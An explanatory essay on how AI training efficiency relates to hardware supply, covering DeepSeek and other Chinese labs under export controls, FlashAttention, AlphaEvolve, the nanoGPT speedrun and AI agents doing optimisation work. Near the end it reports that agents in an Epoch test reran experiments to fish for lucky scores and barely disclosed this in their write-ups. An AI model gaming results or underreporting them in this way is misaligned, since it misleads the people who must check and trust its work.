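Byrnes chose the factors so that they multiply to 600. He presents them as one plausible division and says he did not check it in detail. But the experiment with 49 combinations, which came seven months later and also started from GPT-2, likewise found that data had contributed more than recipes. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy does not say how much each factor contributed, but he names contributors of all four kinds: a newer chip, faster software such as a later version of FlashAttention, a new optimiser called Muon,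 and a dataset of educational web pages.

GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and nanochat only has to match it, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs and most of what later methods achieve at larger scales. It measures a 12.5-fold gain from algorithms and optimisation in seven years, or about 43% a year. This fits the finding that small models have benefited only modestly from better methods since 2017.

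The leaderboard for nanochat also shows how cheap hardware can speed up work on efficiency. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 took 168 hours on 32 chips. Karpathy's version took 3.04 hours on 29 January 2026, and a week later two changes had cut that to 2.76 hours. One of them used 8-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic, which helps only on chips built to handle them, so that gain came partly from hardware. When a training run takes three hours instead of a week, a programmer can try several ideas in a day.

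## Chinese AI laboratories under chip export controls

Whitfill suggested looking for an outside event that changed how much compute some developers had. The closest example is the American restriction on selling AI chips to China, which made chips scarcer for Chinese laboratories while American laboratories kept buying them. If plentiful hardware weakens work on efficiency, scarcity should have strengthened that work in China. The comparison is far from perfect, because the controls changed often, had large gaps and applied to companies that also differed from American ones in other ways.

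### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States introduced the controls in October 2022. The table lists the main steps since then, mostly from Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips for China |
| November 2023 | Stricter limits, which also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
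| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | The government announces that it will not enforce the scheme |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies from abroad |

The January 2026 step loosened the controls. Until then, the default had been to refuse such licences, according to another law firm, Baker McKenzie.

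The November 2026 rule addresses a gap in the earlier ones, which let Chinese companies rent time on advanced chips in other countries' data centres, although the government now disputes that some of these arrangements were legal. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips for a data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already provided more than that amount have 90 days to get a licence. Most chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also need one.

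The threshold is fairly low, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a little over a third of the number used to train the best-known Chinese model. It is set at 12 million on a scale that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H800 scores about 15,800.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800 by altering its H100 to comply with the first export controls. The H800 is as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used in AI training, but chips in the same machine exchange data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers.

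The controls also limited how many chips DeepSeek had. Its network design could support 16,384, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Zhao and colleagues, however, name two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, alongside Google, xAI and Meta as owners of clusters with tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

DeepSeek saved memory by compressing the records of earlier tokens that a Transformer keeps for attention. Attention works through many parallel units called heads, and in the original Transformer each head has its own record. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, and learned matrices reconstruct from it what each head needs. The published figures imply 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, at two bytes a number:

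576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, needs 516,096 bytes of memory per token of text. For a text of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 needs 7 gigabytes and Llama needs 52. The saving mainly makes V3 cheaper to run, not to train.

The mixture-of-experts layers reduce the arithmetic needed for each token. In each layer, a token passes through one expert that all tokens share and eight that the router picks from 256, so it uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

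DeepSeek also did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using the usual 16 bits. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so a program has to scale the numbers to fit. If one number in a large matrix is far bigger than the rest, scaling the whole matrix to fit it can round the others to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an extreme value affected only the numbers in its own group.

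The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test. To limit these errors, DeepSeek's program moved the running totals to more precise circuits on the same chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek spread the model's many experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so the chips constantly had to send tokens to one another. This took about as long as the calculation itself, and chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek therefore wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips calculate with one batch of text while the data for another batch are being sent.

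The model also suited the network. Links between machines were about a third as fast as links inside them, and a token with experts in eight machines would have crossed the slow links eight times. DeepSeek's router chooses experts in no more than four machines. It sends the token to each of those machines once, and the faster links inside carry it to the chosen experts.

Not all of this was a response to the controls. Smaller attention records, fewer operations per token and 8-bit arithmetic save resources on any chip, and a cluster of H100s with the same network cards would also have had slow links between machines. The clearest response to the altered chip was training without tensor parallelism, a method that splits each matrix among the chips in a machine, which then have to exchange results very often. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it because the H800's links made it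 inefficient. Each chip then had to hold more data, so the engineers had to find further ways to save memory.

### Eleven times fewer chip hours

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3's hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, 30.84 million hours would have taken about 21 months, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained a model like Llama on them. This supports the idea that scarcity led the company to a leaner design.

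But nearly all of the elevenfold difference comes from the mixture of experts. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Llama used 9.8 times as many operations per token (2,448/250), which leaves a factor of about 1.1 for everything else. The 8-bit arithmetic and the scheduling seem to have done little more than make up for the slower links and the extra communication between experts, but without them the mixture of experts would have saved much less time. Zhao and colleagues measured utilisation at 39–44% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, depending on how they counted the operations in attention.

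The comparison of hours is also incomplete, because DeepSeek's total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It includes 5,000 hours for post-training, in which V3 learned from the answers of a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, but so few hours can hardly include the training of that model. Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people doubt the reported numbers altogether.

Llama is also easy to beat on efficiency. It came out five months before V3, and Meta had chosen a dense design although mixtures of experts were already well known. Sanderson and colleagues read the ratio as a compute-equivalent gain of about 11, but they warn that the two models differ in too many ways for that figure to be reliable. They prefer an estimate of 7 from Google's Switch Transformer, an earlier mixture-of-experts model that researchers compared with a dense model that used the same compute per token.

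### Which advances need large machines

A shortage of chips does less harm if the best methods also work with little compute. Sanderson and colleagues call an algorithmic advance compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it brings large gains at high compute but little benefit, or even some harm, at low compute.

They used published results to estimate the gain from each advance, then tested several of the advances on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The measured gain is the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed. In the table, sparse attention means that each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention means that all attention heads share one set of keys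 and values.

| Advance | Needs scale? | Published gain | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | No | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
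| Previous three together | No | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention, which saves time instead of operations, scores about 1 but cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware cannot stop all progress, since a laboratory with little compute could still gain up to 3.5-fold from compute-independent advances. The table is a reason for caution about that figure, because the combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. A compute-independent advance would be expected to work equally well at every scale. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the gain cannot be assumed to hold in a model as large as V3.

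The tests of the compute-dependent advances are weaker still. Both improved with model size, as the theory predicts, but neither beat the unmodified model. The results are also inconsistent, because in the larger model both methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, so by the paper's own formula their gains should be at least 1. Sanderson and colleagues did not test mixtures of experts, but other researchers have measured the gains from them at different scales.

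Their more important finding for Chinese laboratories is that the most valuable advances tend to need a lot of compute. DeepSeek's largest saving in training came from a mixture of experts, which by their account helps most in runs of more than 10^23 operations. V3 used about 3.7 × 10^24. A laboratory with a fiftieth of that compute might have gained much less from the same design. DeepSeek had too few chips to train a model like Llama but enough to benefit from a more efficient one, so its success is weak evidence of how a laboratory with far fewer chips would do.

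### Chinese models in 2026

DeepSeek continued to improve efficiency with its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large version, Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and a small one, Flash, which uses 13 billion of 284 billion. Both can process texts of a million tokens. At that length, Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the attention memory that V3.2, an updated V3, would need.

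Most of this saving comes from merging the records of neighbouring tokens. In about half of its layers, Pro combines every four tokens into one record, which leaves 250,000 records for a million tokens, and consults only the 1,024 that seem most relevant. In the other layers, it combines every 128 tokens into one record and consults all of the resulting records, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Every layer also keeps the most recent 128 tokens in full, because they usually matter most for predicting the next word.

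DeepSeek's engineers removed the limit of four machines per token after redesigning how they spread the work over the chips. They also improved how communication overlaps with calculation, which made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in their tests, and they checked the method on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Having learned to work with slow links, DeepSeek now advises chip makers not to keep adding link speed once calculation takes long enough to hide the communication.

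Efficiency did not lead DeepSeek to use less compute, however. Training Pro took about 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3, by the usual estimate, which counts only the parameters each token uses. Only Flash took fewer than V3, by about a quarter, and before post-training it still beat V3.2 on most tests. DeepSeek estimated that Pro in its most thorough mode was three to six months behind the best American models at reasoning.

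Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, seemed to offer an even better example in July 2026. Its model Kimi K3 attracted attention because it came close to the leading American systems with comparatively little compute, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that within days the company stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to meet demand.

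### Chips abroad and answers from American models

The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, offered another explanation for K3. He said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of them in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, by collecting the model's answers on a large scale and changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), an article by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com. These are accusations by one side in a trade dispute, but if they are true, K3 is poor evidence that a scarcity of chips makes laboratories efficient.

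Distillation can make a laboratory look more efficient than it is. It may also be a response to scarcity, since a laboratory that cannot train a large teacher model has a strong reason to learn from someone else's. In that case, scarcity encourages imitation, which may not make the laboratory's methods any more efficient.

Distillation distorts the evidence from test scores much more than the evidence from model design. Learning from an American model could raise K3's or V4's test scores, but it could not reduce the number of bytes V4 stores for each token. V3's low operation count per token also comes from its design. The evidence that DeepSeek engineers efficiently is therefore stronger than the evidence that its models reach high scores with little compute.

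There is more public evidence about Moonshot's access to foreign chips. In early November 2026, it was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). In the week the remote-access rule appeared, it gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Faisal (2026) adds that Moonshot rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers.

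Moonshot does not seem to expect better software to make up for losing overseas chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. The gap would be expected to double if, for example, overseas chips did half of the company's computing and efficiency gains replaced none of it. Moonshot's actual share of overseas chips is not public.

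The forecast also covers only the next release or two, and efficiency work may take longer to produce results. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, is in a similar position. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but according to Faisal the new restrictions could delay it until 2027. Both companies treat chips as hard to replace.

### More efficiency work, or different work

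The main reason to doubt that scarcity led to DeepSeek's methods is that well-supplied laboratories had developed similar ones. Google researchers built the Switch Transformer, and Google's PaLM used multi-query attention, which addresses the same memory problem as DeepSeek's compressed records. Sanderson and colleagues report that multi-query attention cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 in its first tests. OpenAI researchers published a form of sparse attention in 2019. Nvidia's software supported training with 8-bit numbers before DeepSeek trained that way, although Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier large open model that used the option.

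DeepSeek improved on these ideas, and its method of compressing the attention records was a substantial invention. But most of the underlying ideas came from companies with plenty of chips, which also want to save compute because their bills are huge. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft, which also has plenty of chips, is far ahead of DeepSeek in efficiency.

DeepSeek may also have had other reasons to economise. Zhao and colleagues describe the cost of huge clusters as a barrier for small teams and present V3 as part of a company tradition of cheap computing. The chief executive, however, quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the bans on advanced chips were. If both accounts are partly right, a small company with a limited budget might have chosen much the same design without export controls.

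The contrast in efficiency between DeepSeek and American laboratories may be smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek discloses more. It released its models for anyone to download and published its chip hours, its scheduling method and much of its code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't conclude that they do less than DeepSeek to improve efficiency.

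The evidence that scarcity changed the direction of efficiency work is fairly good. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's links, put great effort into hiding communication, and later made sure its methods ran on Huawei's chips. An engineer with unrestricted access to Nvidia's newest chips would have had less reason to do any of this. It is much less certain that scarcity increased the total amount of efficiency work, because nobody has published figures for the effort that Chinese and American laboratories put into it. Economic theory does not settle the question either, since Acemoglu argues that scarcity can either encourage or discourage invention.

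The November 2026 rule could provide a better test of whether scarcity increases efficiency work, because it should hurt companies that rent chips abroad, such as Moonshot, more than Chinese companies that own large clusters at home. If scarcity does have this effect, the operations and memory that Moonshot's models need should fall faster over the next few years than those the cluster owners' models need. Operations and memory are better measures than test scores, which distillation can raise.

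## Efficiency work inside AI companies

The largest AI companies have the most chips and the largest bills for them. Plentiful hardware gives their engineers less reason to write efficient code, but the bills are so large that even a 1% saving is valuable. The evidence suggests that both effects are real, and that companies work hard on the efficiency of the few programs that occupy most of their chips but leave many smaller programs slow.

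### Accuracy papers and idle chips

For *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues classified 60 papers from three leading conferences by what they aimed to improve. Accuracy was the aim of 90% of the papers from ACL (language), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers offered a new efficiency result. Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to report the number of operations alongside accuracy.

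The sample of conference papers was small, and such papers are a poor guide to what companies do, because a company gains little by publishing a technique that lowers its costs. *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz, 2023) found 98 studies on the subject, with considerable growth from 2020 onward. The review did not count papers about accuracy, so the balance between efficiency and accuracy research may not have changed.

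In 2019, Jeon and colleagues reported that jobs in a Microsoft cluster kept their chips busy only about half the time on average. *An Empirical Study on Low GPU Utilization of Deep Learning Jobs* (Gao et al., 2024) examined 400 Microsoft jobs that kept their chips busy half the time or less, and found 706 problems. Nearly half involved data handling, such as a chip waiting while an ordinary processor prepares the next batch. Small code changes would have fixed about 85% of the problems.

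Gao and colleagues deliberately chose inefficient jobs, so their sample doesn't measure how common such jobs are. It does show that people miss easy savings even in a company with a huge computing bill. This is probably because researchers don't pay for the chips their jobs use, so they have little reason to look for waste if a job finishes overnight either way.

### How fully large training runs use their chips

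A chip can be busy and still run far below its peak speed, so developers of large models report utilisation, the share of peak speed they achieve. The table combines calculations from Google's *PaLM* paper (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) with figures from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and its 2025 announcement of Llama 4.

| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | – | 21% |
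| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 | 41% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 32,000 | 39% |

The last figure is Behemoth's 390 trillion operations per second per chip divided by the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's H100. Meta trained the model with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, so utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak was 20%.

A training run at 40% utilisation could become at most 2.5 times as fast, even with perfect software. *MegaScale* (2024), by engineers at ByteDance and Peking University, reported 55% utilisation on 12,288 chips, 1.34 times the speed of Nvidia's open-source training software. Large runs could still run faster, but they have far less room for improvement than the Python program for matrix multiplication, which used 0.001% of its machine's peak speed.

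### FlashAttention: more arithmetic in less time

Nvidia's A100 chip (2020) can do about 400 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number from its main memory. It has about 20 megabytes of much faster memory beside its arithmetic circuits. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao, Fu and colleagues rearranged the attention calculation so that most intermediate results stay in this faster memory.

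The standard method has three steps:

1. Compare every token with every other token and write the scores to main memory.
2. Read the scores back, turn them into weights that add up to 1, and write the weights to main memory.
3. Read the weights back and use them to average the tokens' values.

With 16 attention heads, 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each produce 1.07 billion attention scores. The chip moves 2.1 gigabytes each time it writes or reads them.

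FlashAttention instead loads a small block of tokens into the fast memory, computes their scores, uses them immediately and discards them. Each token's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. The program does not have that sum until it has processed the last block, so it keeps two running totals.

Suppose four tokens have exponentials of 1, 3, 4 and 2, and values of 10, 20, 5 and 30. After the first two tokens, the weighted total is 1 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70, and the sum of the exponentials is 4. The other two add 4 × 5 + 2 × 30 = 80 to the first total and 6 to the second. The average is 150/10 = 15, exactly what the standard method gives. (The real program also rescales both totals when it meets a larger score, to keep the exponentials from growing too large.)

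Training needs the scores a second time, to work out how to adjust the network. FlashAttention computes them again because that is faster than fetching them. Dao and colleagues measured both methods on an A100, using a medium-sized GPT-2:

| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

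FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic in less than a fifth of the time, so a study that counts operations would show it as slightly less efficient. The whole model trained 3 times as fast with FlashAttention as with a popular open-source library, and 1.7 times as fast as with Nvidia's tuned code.

University researchers introduced the method five years after the Transformer, although Nvidia engineers had published the trick with running totals in 2018. The delay may have been due to how little there was to gain earlier, rather than to neglect by companies with large computing bills. In GPT-3, which handled 2,048 tokens at a time, comparing tokens and averaging their values took only about 3% of the arithmetic. That share grows with the length of the text, so the saving became more valuable as developers moved to longer texts.

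### AlphaEvolve and the value of 0.7%

Google has put considerable effort into savings of around 1%. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each new version. The best versions become the starting point for further changes.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no other job can use. The new rule leaves fewer machines in this state and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

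In February 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, mostly on servers and data centres. 0.7% of the midpoint is about $1.3 billion, enough to pay 6,300 engineers for a year at the $200,000 assumed earlier. This estimate is rough because it treats recovered capacity as equivalent to newly bought equipment, but even a tenth of that sum would justify a large team.

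AlphaEvolve also improved the software that trains Gemini, Google's family of language models. It made one kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time. In another test, AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster. It reduced the time needed to optimize kernels from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

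An automated search found savings of less than 1% in Google's job-scheduling system, possibly because engineers had already been improving it for more than a decade. This result and the Microsoft jobs suggest that companies tune shared systems closely but don't tune individual researchers' programs. The formula for the value of a saving predicts the same pattern, because a saving is worth more in a program that uses more compute.

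### Work that keeps utilisation level

Utilisation fell from 46% for PaLM to 39% for Behemoth three years later, but the useful speed of the whole cluster rose about 16-fold because the chips became faster and more numerous. These changes also make high utilisation harder to maintain, since faster chips spend more of their time waiting for data and larger clusters spend more time exchanging it. The drop is therefore not evidence that engineers achieved nothing. Meta reported a smaller drop, from 43% to 41%, when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips.

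In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that much optimisation only keeps utilisation from falling. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips at 60% of their peak, the equivalent of 6,000 chips at full capacity. It buys another 10,000, but slower communication lowers utilisation to 40%, so the equivalent rises only to 8,000. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, which raises the equivalent to 12,000.

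An outsider who sees that the number of chips has doubled and utilisation has not changed gives hardware all the credit. The company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. Multiplying that by the doubling in chips gives a threefold gain, but the cluster is only twice as fast. Crediting only the chips is also misleading, because without the engineering they would have made the cluster only a third faster. Chips and engineering are complements here, so the doubling cannot be divided into a separate share for each.

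New number formats cause the same problem. When a chip can calculate quickly with fewer bits, engineers have to make training work at that precision, and the gain can count as progress in hardware, in software or in both. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflated the guess, but this is speculation about how Anthropic counts these gains, and Byrnes admits that the number confuses him.

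FlashAttention's later versions show that efficiency work may have to be redone for new chips. The second version reached 50–73% of the A100's peak speed but only 35% of the faster H100's. The third, written for the H100, reached 75% of that chip's peak. *FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports 71% on Nvidia's next generation of chips. Each version took substantial engineering, but most of the gain in absolute speed came from the new chips.

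Byrnes thinks this kind of work can make a careless first version perhaps 20 times as fast, and can still bring a threefold gain months later. The gains cannot continue exponentially on the same chip, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take up less than one bit.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much people can speed up training without changing the hardware. Contestants train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a collection of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. The main track starts from the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

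METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors. The record time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold gain. Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) lists a June claim of 77.34 seconds, which would make the gain 35-fold. Hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would have brought a gain of less than threefold over the same two years.

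METR classified the records by where the ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Gain |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 |

The factors multiply to roughly the total, so most of the gain came from adding known methods to an old design. Fairly simple changes account for about 21-fold of it. The 31-fold gain works out to more than sixfold a year over the 22 months of the contest, but only 1.6-fold a year over the seven years since GPT-2, during which researchers developed many of the methods.

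In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach used the second rate and noted that it nearly equals the rate he and his colleagues had estimated for models trained with 10^18 operations. He found that nearly all the gain came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1, probably because the starting program already used FlashAttention and other well-tuned software.

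That factor may be too low. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough savings for each change during part of 2025. Changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds, and engineering changes saved about 9, including 3 from a newer version of FlashAttention. The engineering changes cut the running time by 6–7% in three months. In 2024, updating PyTorch, the software library that the program runs on, had by itself made training 9% faster. Together, those two gains multiply to a speedup of more than 1.1 times. Gundlach's total could still be right if some of the changes that removed operations also made the chips harder to keep busy, as happened with small image networks.

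To estimate what earlier engineering had achieved, Gundlach compared the $43,000 to $50,000 cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with the $672 Andrej Karpathy spent to match it in 2024. Cheaper hardware reduced the cost by a factor of about 10, and fewer operations reduced it by another factor of 3. This leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for better use of the chips, though Gundlach warns that errors in the data could make it much smaller or larger.

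The contest saves very little money. The first record run would have cost about $20 at the early September 2026 price of $3.28 an hour for an H100, and the run claimed in June about 56 cents. People evidently optimise for reasons other than saving money, such as enjoyment or reputation. But the results can be much more valuable outside the contest. The optimiser Muon, which one contestant introduced in the third record, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other tricks may work only on very small models. METR also points out that the records omit failed attempts, so nobody knows how much work the 31-fold gain required.

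### When agents do the tuning

AI agents, language models that write and run programs on their own, could change the incentive by making optimisation cheap. Anthropic once asked applicants for performance-engineering jobs to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated machine. Yi's *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in a casual session, about the same as the best human result in two hours. With two hours in a more elaborate set-up, it reached 1,579. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug and optimise training systems.

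The clearest public example comes from cryptography. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to a given large number. A list of challenge numbers from 1991 lets people test how large a number they can factor. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reported that factoring a 250-digit number, the record in 2020, took about 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors using the open-source program CADO-NFS.

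The factoring record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, first factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* initially reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, but later accounts credited graphics chips and AI agents. Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again by using Claude to factor RSA-896, which has 270 digits.

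technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, summarises how Weis did it. Claude adapted CADO-NFS to graphics chips and managed the calculation, which ran for ten days on up to 2,048 chips whenever they had no more important work. It used about 30 GPU-years, which implies an average of about 1,100 chips. At $3.28 an hour, renting them would have cost roughly $860,000. The underlying method was no faster in any meaningful way, and *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break".

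A rough calculation shows how much faster the old program could have been. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, told Scientific American that the 260-digit number should take about three times as much computation as the 250-digit one. If ten more digits triple the work again, RSA-896 would have taken about 24,000 core-years on the processors of 2020. By that estimate, one graphics chip did the work of about 800 cores. Graphics chips had been available all along, but nobody was spending enough on computing for the savings to cover the cost of months of expert work on an old challenge.

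Agents make such work worthwhile for smaller users. In the earlier example, an engineer cut a program's compute by 10% while hardware prices fell, and the work paid for itself only if the compute bill was more than about $1 million a year. If an agent can do the same work for $5,000 instead of $200,000, the threshold falls to about $25,000 a year. Programs that people now leave slow, such as those in Gao and colleagues' sample, would be a natural place to start.

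### Tuning known code and inventing methods

Agents have been less successful at finding new methods. METR found four speedrun records that credited an AI agent alongside a human, and none contained a deep idea. One agent did find that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, a bug humans had missed. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, since most recent human records were no deeper.

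The company Prime Intellect tested agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and mainly allows changes to how the weights are adjusted. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. The agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. The chip time was worth tens of thousands of dollars, though the company used chips that were otherwise idle.

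A later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, started 18 models at 3,290 steps without internet access, when the human record was 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the best ones did better because they tested those ideas more carefully, for example by repeating experiments with uncertain results and returning to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed.

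Fable 5 did far worse when the task was to invent a technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to devise a new post-training technique. The target was the gain from a recent technique, devised by humans, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper about that technique, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the target gain, while Fable 5's did not improve performance.

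On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower and seemed to copy known techniques. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. If people have to check every result for such inflation, the agents' work costs more than it appears to.

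How easily results could be checked may explain part of the difference between the two tests. Prime Intellect accepted a record only after eight runs from fixed starting points, which made lucky results rare. Checking an RSA factorization is easier still, since anyone can multiply the two primes. But in Epoch's test, even newer models that had probably seen the human technique during training did not fully match it, so they also had trouble carrying out a complex idea.

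In at least one case, agents helped find better methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a more efficient way to factor such keys and reduced the resources needed to forge signatures made with them. Because experts took part, this is weak evidence of what agents can invent alone.

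How long cheap optimisation could keep lowering costs depends on whether it only tunes existing methods or also invents new ones. If agents raised a cluster's utilisation from 40% to 60%, they would make it 1.5 times as fast once, and they might repeat part of that gain whenever new chips lowered utilisation again. The compute needed to reach a given result will keep falling every year only if somebody keeps finding better methods.

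## Forecasts for a slowdown in computing growth

AI companies have never been through a long slowdown in computing growth, so any forecast of its effects depends on how hardware and algorithms are related. If the two are substitutes, companies that get fewer new chips will work harder on efficiency, and better algorithms will make up part of the loss. If algorithmic progress needs growing compute, it will slow down too, as Robin Hanson predicted in 2013 for algorithms that run on serial hardware.

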